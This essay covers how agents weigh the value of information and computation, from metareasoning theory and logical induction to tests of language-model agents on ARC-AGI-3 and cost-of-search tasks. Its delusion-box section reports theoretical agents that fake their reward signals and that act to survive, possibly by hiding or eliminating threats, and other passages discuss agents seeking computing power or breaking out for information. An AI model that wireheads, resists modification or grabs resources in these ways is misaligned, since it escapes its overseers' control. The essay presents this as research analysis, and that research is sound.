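The AI in the off-switch game may be unsure what people want, but it works out its best move instantly and without using any resources, as do the agents in the earlier models. These agents also exist outside their worlds, so nothing that happens there can damage their sensors or rewrite their maps. Real agents need time and energy to calculate, and their cameras, memories and processors are objects that they or others can alter.

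### What a calculation is worth

Suppose a robot has to choose one of three routes. It has complete maps and timetables, so it needs no more observations, but it has not yet worked out what they imply for routes A and B. Route A is equally likely to be worth 1.5 or −1.5, and route B is equally likely to be worth 1.75 or 0.25. Route C is worth 0.5. Working out the value of either A or B reduces the robot's payoff by 0.2. These numbers, apart from the value of C, come from an example in *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014).

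| What the robot does | Average value of the route it takes | Average cost of calculating | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes B at once | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Works out A, then chooses | 1.25 | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| Works out B, then chooses | 1.125 | 0.2 | 0.925 |
| Works out B, and then A only if B is worth 0.25 | 1.375 | 0.3 | 1.075 |
| Works out both | 1.375 | 0.4 | 0.975 |

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a theory of such choices in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the *value of computation*, which is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent does a calculation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the calculations involved. Here the value is 0.05 for working out A and 0.075 for working out B. The agent keeps calculating while any calculation has a positive value, and then acts.

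A calculation, like a sensor reading, changes the agent's beliefs and carries a penalty, although it brings in no new information from outside. Hay and colleagues can therefore treat thinking as a separate decision problem in which the actions are calculations. They prove that the average number of calculations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty per calculation. For the robot, this limit is 0.375 ÷ 0.2, or 1.875, and the best plan in the table uses 1.5 on average.

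Like a reading in the tiger problem, a calculation that isn't worth doing by itself can be worthwhile because of what may follow it. A robot that looked only one calculation ahead would reject working out B, which loses 0.075 by itself, and would start with A. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever such a short-sighted agent calculates, the optimal agent would calculate too, but the short-sighted one often stops too early. The best calculation also depends on the value of options that need no calculation. If route C were worth 0.3 instead of 0.5, the robot should start with A.

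When an agent simulates an action instead of trying it out, a crash is no worse for the agent than a success. It can therefore simulate actions that look bad, even though a method designed for real trials would avoid them.

I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free information, suggested in 1968 that chess programs could choose which moves to examine by the value of examining them. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, built such a program for the board game Othello. The program assumed that it had to look only one calculation ahead. They showed that this assumption is wrong in general, but the program still soundly beat a standard search program. Russell, in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, later tested an improved version against a standard program that looked six moves ahead. The selective program won six games to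 two. Eight games are too few to show which program was stronger, but the selective program examined only about 76,000 positions, compared with 4.6 million for its opponent.

### Deciding how long to decide

To find the best line in the table, the robot has to compare all the lines, which also takes calculation. Even the best line gains only 0.075 over taking B at once, so the robot should skip the comparison if the calculation would reduce its payoff by more than that. But working out whether to skip it takes further calculation.

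Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Because deliberation takes effort, the person also has to choose a way of deciding on the amount, then a way of choosing among ways of deciding, and so on without end. Some theorists have tried to prove that these problems converge as levels are added, so that there is a best choice at the limit. Thorstad replies that real people don't face decision problems with infinitely many levels, and that each extra level takes more effort to solve and adds less benefit.

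Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by asking which program, of all those a given machine can run, would perform best in its environment. They ask this because a chess program that always finds the right move is of little use if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long, and because choosing the ideal series of calculations for each move is often harder than choosing the move. They call an agent with the best program *bounded-optimal*. Such a program may follow a crude rule without checking whether the rule is worth following.

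Russell and Subramanian constructed bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as their example. The work of choosing shifts to the designer, who has to find the program but does so only once, and the program may then make thousands of decisions. If the robot had to choose a route a thousand times, a built-in rule to work out B first would gain 75 in total.

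### What a very small memory can do

An agent with little memory can still do well if it has the right program. In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) define a bounded agent as one with finitely many internal states, a rule for updating its state after each action and observation, and a policy that depends only on the current state. Computer scientists call such a machine a finite automaton.

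*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) reports a test of such machines. In each round, the agent makes either a safe move worth 0 or a risky one worth 1 in good conditions and −1 in bad conditions. Conditions change with probability 0.001 per round. The agent never sees its payoff, but after a risky move it receives one of four signals. Their probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in good conditions, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in bad conditions.

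The automaton plays safe in one of its internal states, which it leaves at random from time to time to try the risky move. In the other states it plays the risky move, going up one state after the most favourable signal and down one after the least favourable. It ignores the two middle signals.

| Agent | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Plays at random, or always makes the same move | 0 |
| Automaton with two states | more than 0.15 |
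| Automaton with five states | more than 0.4 |
| Always knows the true conditions | 0.5 |

A short calculation shows how the two-state automaton manages this. Suppose it leaves the safe state with probability 0.2 per round. In good conditions it returns with probability 0.1, so it spends two thirds of its time on the risky move. In bad conditions it returns with probability 0.4 and spends only a third of its time on the risky move. Its average payoff is therefore about (2/3 − 1/3) ÷ 2, or 0.17. Two states take one bit of memory, and five take less than two and a half bits.

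These results depend on the world changing slowly, because the automaton needs many rounds to benefit from what it has learned. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the payoff approaches the ideal as the automaton's number of states grows, provided that changes in the world also become rare quickly enough.

A small memory also makes the order of evidence matter. Halpern and colleagues describe work by Andrea Wilson on automata that must judge a fact that never changes. An agent with unlimited memory would count the signals, so their order would make no difference. But the best small automaton is very unlikely to leave its most extreme states. If early misleading signals push only one of two copies into an extreme state, the two can therefore reach opposite conclusions, even if they started in neighbouring states and received the same signals.

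### Probability without logical omniscience

Halpern and colleagues also consider someone who is shown a number and asked whether it is prime. A correct answer wins $1,000, a wrong answer loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. If the number is large, many people would sensibly pass, even though they can see it. To represent their uncertainty, the model has to include "impossible" states, in which a number that is not prime counts as prime.

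Ordinary probability theory does not allow an agent to be uncertain about a fact that calculation alone could settle. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate this with the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. If the claim about π is true, it is true in every possible world, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of that digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation.

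*Embedded Agency* explains why an agent can't deal with its uncertainty about mathematics just by assigning rough probabilities to statements and updating them whenever it proves something. No computable set of probabilities can respect all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so the agent starts without a correct hypothesis. As it proves more theorems, its beliefs can swing wildly instead of settling.

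Garrabrant and colleagues instead treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.3 means anyone may buy or sell the share for 30 cents. A separate process slowly proves theorems. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. The traders include every strategy that a program can carry out reasonably fast, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

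Suppose the market prices "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for one distant digit after another. A trader who sells a share in each will have to pay out $1 on about a tenth of them, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. To prevent this, the price must move towards 10 cents, long before anyone has calculated the digits. The prices then reflect a statistical pattern in facts that are not random.

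Another trader can exploit inconsistent prices. If a statement and its negation each cost 45 cents, the trader can buy both for 90 cents and hold shares worth exactly $1 together. This has to count as a profit even if neither statement can ever be proved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that this is why the market values a trader's shares in every world that obeys the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not", instead of waiting for a proof.

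Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard, and prove that its beliefs become logically consistent in the limit. It also learns what its own current beliefs are and comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. But they call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, and its guarantees give little information about how long the agent must wait. It also does not decide what to think about, and an agent would need the value of computation to do that.

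### Whether bounded agents would seek computing power

Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggested, without a theorem to support it, that bounded agents would seek computing power and hard-to-compute truths. The robot choosing a route shows why this is plausible. If calculations were free, the robot could expect 1.375 instead of 1.075. It would therefore give up as much as 0.3 for a processor that made them free, while an omniscient robot would give up nothing for one.

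In the Bit Universe, computing can increase the resources an agent takes as much as sensing does. Suppose the agent can see all eight hidden bits in region *g*, but they are in a code that takes one unit of energy per bit to decipher. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the agent burns 12 bits of *h* on average. This is as many as the agent that had to spend energy on readings, and three times as many as the omniscient agent.

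The demand for computing power has limits, however. No processor could improve the robot's choice of route by more than 0.375, and an agent that already knows the best move in every position of a simple game gains nothing from a faster processor. Marvin Minsky speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. That fear makes most sense when a goal might need an enormous search and the agent cannot tell in advance how much searching will be enough.

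Hard-to-compute truths vary even more in their usefulness. A distant digit of π would never change most agents' choices, while a faster method for searching or planning would help many of them. Such a method also never goes out of date, unlike a record of whether a switch is on. General methods of reasoning are therefore more likely to be useful for most goals than facts about the current state.

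Facts about the state can also save computation. Halpern and colleagues describe a secret worth $1,000,000 in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. The first 20 digits contain no information about the secret, and an agent with no limit on attempts would not need them. For an agent with time for about a million attempts, knowing the first 20 digits raises the chance of opening the safe from about one in a million to certainty.

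### A map inside the world it describes

*Embedded Agency* contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold every possible version of it in his head. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so her model of that world must be smaller than the world itself. For example, an agent made of 100 bits in a 1,000-bit world cannot store a separate record of the other 900.

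An agent smaller than its world could still store a short description of that world if the world followed a pattern. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such an agent might know the correct laws and the exact starting conditions, yet be able to work out only roughly what follows from them. Its small size can therefore leave it with logical uncertainty even when its description contains no mistakes.

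A map can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction, while the builders read each map and deliberately build something else, so no map of the finished road can be right. The same problem arises when two agents try to predict each other. If each runs a complete simulation of the other, neither simulation ever finishes. AIXI has this problem too, because it considers only worlds that a program could generate, which, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes, excludes a world that contains another AIXI.

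*Reflective oracles* offer a mathematical solution. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can, such as whether a given program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle cannot answer such questions about machines that use it, because some of them could do the opposite of whatever it predicted. A reflective oracle answers at random in those cases. Agents that use it can include one another in their models of the world, much as players of rock-paper-scissors can predict each other's probabilities without knowing the next move. But these agents still need unlimited computing power.

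Sensors inside the world can break, and an agent can allow for this by treating the sensor's condition as another hidden part of the state. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem thinks there is a 10% chance that its hearing has failed and now reports left or right at random. After hearing the tiger twice on the left, it is 94% sure the tiger is there, compared with 97% if it trusted its hearing completely.

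### The delusion box

An agent may also alter its own sensors. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a *delusion box*, any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They ask which agents based on AIXI would use the box after exploring enough to be nearly sure that it exists.

An agent that seeks reward uses the box to set its reward signal to the maximum. If it could otherwise expect an average reward of *r*, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will do this once it believes the box works with a probability above 1/(2 − *r*), if not sooner. For an average reward of 0.5, that threshold is about 67%.

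An agent whose goal is defined by its observations uses the box when faking the right observations is quicker than achieving the goal. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal was to see a clean floor could feed its camera a picture of one. An agent that tries to predict its observations correctly feeds itself a signal that is easy to predict.

An agent that seeks knowledge has no such reason to use the box. Its goal is to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. If 16 worlds are equally likely, a yes-or-no observation can rule out half of them, and four such observations can leave only one. A signal the agent wrote itself would be the same in all 16 worlds, so it would rule out none. Ring and Orseau argue that this agent would not consistently use the box and may be the best design for a general AI.

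That recommendation is based only on whether the agent deceives itself. For the agents in the earlier sections, an observation had value only if it could improve a choice, whereas this agent seeks information for its own sake. It would survey every field for ore it had no use for, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid damaging what it studies. Recording static could also serve its goal just as well as studying physics, because each random bit from a noisy instrument rules out half of the programs that could have produced the data.

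Ring and Orseau then let the world rewrite the agent's program. The reward-seeking agent now behaves as if its only aim were to survive, because it can keep its maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact. It can fake the reward signal without changing its other observations, so it can still watch for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations they would need to protect themselves, so they might look for a safe place to use the box, which could mean hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, but only so it can keep learning.

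Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that designers define an agent's utility over its model of the world instead of over its observations. This choice can determine whether the agent protects its sensors or corrupts them. In the tiger problem, the agent is rewarded for opening the correct door, whatever it hears. If it rewired its hearing to always report "left", it would gain nothing and lose a sensor worth 5.16 in the single-round version. An agent rewarded for hearing "left" would rewire its hearing at once.

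Hibbard's proposal needs an accurate map, since an agent can only pursue goals about the world as its map represents it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that agents with inaccurate maps have simpler problems to worry about. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

### Problems that still lack a theory

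Logical induction, reflective oracles and the value of computation all have formal theories. The delusion box has a formal definition, but Ring and Orseau present most of their conclusions as "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where possible.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares could represent an embedded agent only crudely, using devices they call ad hoc. In their model, an agent could "die" by losing every action that has an effect, or gain computing power by acting at every step instead of once every hundred steps.

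For other problems, Demski and Garrabrant offer descriptions and examples but no general solution. Bayesian theory describes rational belief for an agent that is outside its world, but they know of no equally strong theory for an agent too small to store even one complete hypothesis about its world. There is also no good account of how an agent should switch between a map of tables and chairs and a map of atoms, or of what it should do if the things it values do not appear in a better map.

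Even choosing between two actions becomes difficult once the agent's own decision is part of its model of the world. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take $5 or $10 and knows its own program. It looks for a proof that one choice pays more than the other. If it proves that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields nothing, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

Suppose the agent found a proof of the claim "if the agent takes $10, it gets nothing". It would then take the $5, so "the agent takes $10" would be false. In logic, a false statement implies anything, so the claim would be true. A proof of the claim would therefore make it true, and Löb's theorem says that whenever one can prove this about a claim, one can prove the claim itself. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5, and further thought does not correct the mistake.

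## How AI agents gather information in practice

An agent built on a language model chooses its actions by writing text, such as a command to a robot or a search query. Its designers don't normally give it a belief state or a formula for the value of information, so researchers have to test whether it gathers information when doing so would help. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, tested five agents on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. In the ordinary version, the arm goes wherever the agent sends it. In the perturbed version, a miscalibrated controller adds the same error to every command, and the agent has to discover this itself.

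Four of the agents start on the task and change their plans when something goes wrong. The fifth, InfoSeeker, is prompted to run small tests before planning, such as moving the arm to several places and measuring where it ends up. With Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 as the language model, InfoSeeker succeeded in 100% of ordinary attempts and 80% of perturbed ones, compared with 100% and 6% for the strongest of the other agents.

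The table gives success rates for all the perturbed tasks, with two language models.

| What the agent does not know | InfoSeeker, Gemini | Best other agent, Gemini | InfoSeeker, GPT-4o | Best other agent, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm's controller is miscalibrated | 80% | 6% | 22% | 12% |
| A mobile robot's controls are reversed | 46% | 18% | 44% | 8% |
| A paint container is already dirty | 80% | 60% | 78% | 76% |
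| Some paint tubes have the wrong label | 14% | 6% | 36% | 10% |
| Which block is in store, with one stack to build | 62% | 22% | 34% | 20% |
| Which block is in store, with several stacks to build | 34% | 36% | 26% | 50% |

InfoSeeker gained nothing on tasks with several stacks to build. It completed only about 40% of them even in the ordinary version, so planning was probably the main difficulty. Steps spent looking also counted toward the 100-step limit on each attempt. In the arm tests, one model reached 80% and the other 22% with the same prompt, which shows that telling an agent to look is not enough, since it must also choose a useful test and draw the right conclusion from it. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the experiment measures the effect of a prompt, not what the models would do without one.

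### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a test in which agents have to explore. It consists of video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. The designers ran up to a million random actions in each game to check that nobody could pass the later levels by luck. People can solve all the games, but the best AI models scored below 1% in March 2026.

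The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it takes. Under the formula in *Schema* (2026), an agent that takes *a* actions on a level earns (*h*/*a*)² for it, up to a maximum of 1.15, where *h* is the human baseline. Later levels count for more, and the total cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that completed every level with twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%, and one that needed ten times as many would score 1%. An agent can therefore score very low because it explored wastefully, even if it completed every level. Unlike the robot choosing between routes, the agent is not penalized for thinking, because only actions that affect the game count.

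Some of the early difficulty came from poor memory, as OpenAI explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh before each move. It scored 13.3% on the 25 public games with this software, and 38.3% on the same games when it kept its reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

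ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark's standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserves the model's reasoning. On 96% of levels in the second setup, it took fewer actions than the median for people who completed the level. On average, it took about half as many. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

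In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result to the software around it. The software clearly mattered, but it did not choose the actions. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of memory help but scored only 38.3% on the public games.

Taking few actions does not show that a model weighs the actions it spends exploring against the value of what it learns, because a model that works out the rules quickly will take few actions whether or not it is trying to save them. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually acts about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even in games they could solve. OpenAI points out that nobody tells the models how the test scores them, and they can't see their scores as they play.

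Agents can also explore well without being trained to. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that tests its ideas about a game's rules with short sequences of actions. It keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. The system has no learned exploration policy and did not train on the test games, but it scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without internet access.

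### Looking things up at a price

ARC-AGI-3 compares agents with people, whereas *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) compares them with the best possible policy on a small problem. One of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can commit to a box, which ends the game, or check one first, which multiplies its eventual reward by a known factor γ between 0 and 1. The paper's rule is to commit to a box once the probability that it holds the prize exceeds γ, and otherwise to check the likeliest box.

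This rule is exact for two boxes but can lead to one check too many when there are three. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and γ is 0.6, committing at once is worth 0.5, while checking first is worth 0.48. The loss is small, so the rule is still a useful standard.

Ding and colleagues ran 100 games with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They varied whether the prompt stated the probabilities and whether the model could reason in writing before it acted.

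| Player | Games in which it followed the rule | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Model with neither | 11% | 0.441 |
| Model that could reason | 23% | 0.476 |
| Model that knew the probabilities | 20% | 0.436 |
| Model with both | 94% | 0.625 |
| The rule itself | 100% | 0.649 |

An agent needs the probabilities to follow the rule reliably, so the 23% partly reflects missing information. The model that scored 20% had every number it needed but could not reason before acting. Even a small model could work out when to look if it had the numbers and could reason first.

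In practice, an agent has to estimate the probabilities itself. In a second experiment, Ding and colleagues asked the same model 1,000 questions, many of them about obscure facts, and let it search once for each answer. Searching multiplied the reward by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. If searching halves the reward and leads to the right answer 58% of the time, the agent should search only when its chance of being right without searching is below 29%.

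The model's stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by an average of 62 percentage points. Most of this must have been overconfidence, because the model could answer only 23% of the questions without searching. Its average reward was still 0.283, higher than if it had never searched (0.226) or always searched (0.213). When Ding and colleagues corrected its confidence using results from other questions and included the corrected figure in the prompt, the average reward rose to 0.293.

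*Position* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues for a different standard, that an agent should use an external tool only if it cannot complete the task reliably by reasoning about what it already has. Needless tool use, on this view, deprives the agent of the chance to improve its own reasoning. This standard can recommend less or more searching than the value of information justifies. An agent that is 90% sure of an answer may still gain from a search that barely reduces its reward. If searching would cut the reward by 90%, an agent with a 20% chance of being right should guess, even if searching would raise that chance to 58%. With a reward of 1 for a correct guess, its expected reward is 0.2 if it guesses and 0.058 if it searches first.

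A related problem is choosing tools before using any of them. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) considers an agent that works down a ranked list of tools and can stop at any point. The ranking shows which tools look most relevant but not how many are worth choosing. The paper defines the right stopping point by comparing the tools chosen so far with every longer selection from the list. Considering only the next tool would fail when two tools are useful only together, like the first two readings in the tiger problem.

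An agent can also ask the user, which takes the user's time and attention. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a built-in calculation that estimates how much a question would improve its decision and subtracts the burden on the user. They tested the agent on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules for each task, by up to 1.36 points of utility when the burden of asking was high.

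An agent that is good at exploring games may still fail to find out what a user wants. In a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user meant. This is a reviewer's judgement, not a measurement. If it is right, asking the user a question might have prevented some of the model's mistakes, but an agent has no reason to ask when it is sure of its interpretation.

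### Getting information and using it

An agent may do badly because it lacks information or because it can't use what it has. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* separates these causes by presenting the same problems, including managing stock and planning routes, in three ways. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than a fixed default policy, and 1 means it matched the best possible result with full information.

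| How the agent meets the problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The whole problem in writing | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Step by step, with all the numbers revealed | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Step by step, with numbers the agent must find | 0.204 | 0.815 |

Having to find the numbers lowered the score by only 0.027 before training and 0.060 afterwards. The first difference is small partly because the untrained model scored so low even when given the numbers that its score could not fall much further. Its main difficulty was acting over many steps, where an early purchase limits later ones. Even a perfect agent might not score 1 in the last version, because it has to use some of its turns to find the numbers.

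In one run, the untrained model inspected four of eight items before acting, while the trained model inspected all eight and achieved the best possible result. In the earlier example, where each inspection carried a penalty, training made the model inspect fewer options. These two examples suggest that the model learned when to inspect, rather than just to inspect more or less, but they may not be typical.

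### Checking before acting

A program written for comma-separated columns will misread a data file that uses semicolons. Ding and colleagues used this kind of mistake to test whether an agent checks its assumptions only when checking is worthwhile. The agent sees a file's name but not its format, and must write a program that reads the file and answers a question about it. Three features of the format are unknown, and guessing from the name gives the right value for each about 67% of the time. The agent can test a feature or run a program based on its best guess, and each test or run multiplies the final reward by a factor below 1.

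The best order depends on these factors. Suppose each test preserves 90% of the reward and the agent can tell when a run has failed. If a run preserves 95%, running the program on the best guess and testing all three features only if it fails has a value of 0.74, compared with 0.69 for testing all three first. If a run preserves only 66%, the values are 0.42 and 0.48, so testing first is better.

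Reinforcement learning raised the model's average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, but did not teach it to respond to these differences. The trained agent always ran a test before its first attempt, however large the penalty for a test was relative to the penalty for a failed run. When Ding and colleagues gave the agent estimated probabilities for each format and trained it with them, it sometimes ran the program first, and did so less often as the penalty for failed runs increased. This agent's average reward was 0.268.

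Agents that build an explicit model of their environment can check it against what they observe. ARC Prize watched GPT-6 Astra build software models of the games in a setup that let it write its own programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to plan routes, another to model the guards' patrols, and a third to compare its predictions with what it saw. Because the games' rules involve no chance, a single failed prediction proves the model is wrong. An agent with a noisy sensor would need several readings to reach the same conclusion.

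Omohundro predicted that AI systems would sometimes break in to get information. ARC Prize saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of the restricted environment in which its programs ran, but this is only weak evidence against the prediction, because Astra could learn all it needed by playing.

### Habit or calculation

The theory describes what an agent would do if it maximised expected utility. A real agent may instead gather information because training rewarded it for doing so, or because a prompt told it to. This difference matters when predicting how the agent will respond to a change in the usefulness of information or in the resources needed to get it.

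One way to distinguish calculation from habit is to change only the penalty for looking. An agent that calculates will stop looking once the penalty exceeds the value of the information, while an agent with a habit will continue. By this standard, the trained file-reading agent had a habit of testing first. The model that knew the probabilities in the box game behaved much more like an agent that calculates, since it adapted to different penalties and probabilities. This shows the model could do the calculation when the prompt supplied the numbers, but not that it does so in ordinary use.

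An experimenter could also make the information useless while keeping its price fixed. For example, the prompt could tell the file-reading agent that its program handles commas and semicolons equally well. An agent that valued information for its effect on decisions would then skip the test.

The single-round tiger problem could distinguish an agent that plans ahead from one that values each reading separately. If each reading reduces the reward by 2, the agent that plans ahead should start listening, while the other should walk away. If each reading reduces it by 3, both should walk away.

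Researchers could test the influence of training directly by training two copies of a model, one with a bonus for every question it asked and the other with rewards only for results. They could then remove the bonus and penalize both copies for each question. If only the first copy kept asking when the penalty outweighed the benefit of the answers, the bonus would have created a habit.

Even a model rewarded only for results may not learn to explicitly compare the price of information with its benefit. *CaRT* (2025) trains a model to stop asking questions by using its success rate at each point as the reward, and describes what the model learns as a kind of "implicit value function". Such a model might stop at the right time in familiar tasks without making the comparison. Testing it with unfamiliar prices and tasks would show how far its judgement carries over.

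Evidence is mixed on how well trained skills carry over to new kinds of problem. After training on three kinds of problem, the model in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* improved by 0.63 on other optimisation problems, but by only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of problems that required a different kind of decision or restricted what the agent could inspect. These scores combine gathering information with planning and acting, so it is unclear which skills failed to carry over.

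An agent's written reasoning may not show what its decision depends on. Ding and colleagues found that a question-answering model sometimes mentioned the price of a search but did not consistently take it into account. It tended to answer if it had a plausible answer and to search otherwise. To find out whether the price affects the agent's decision, an experimenter has to change the price and see whether the decision changes.
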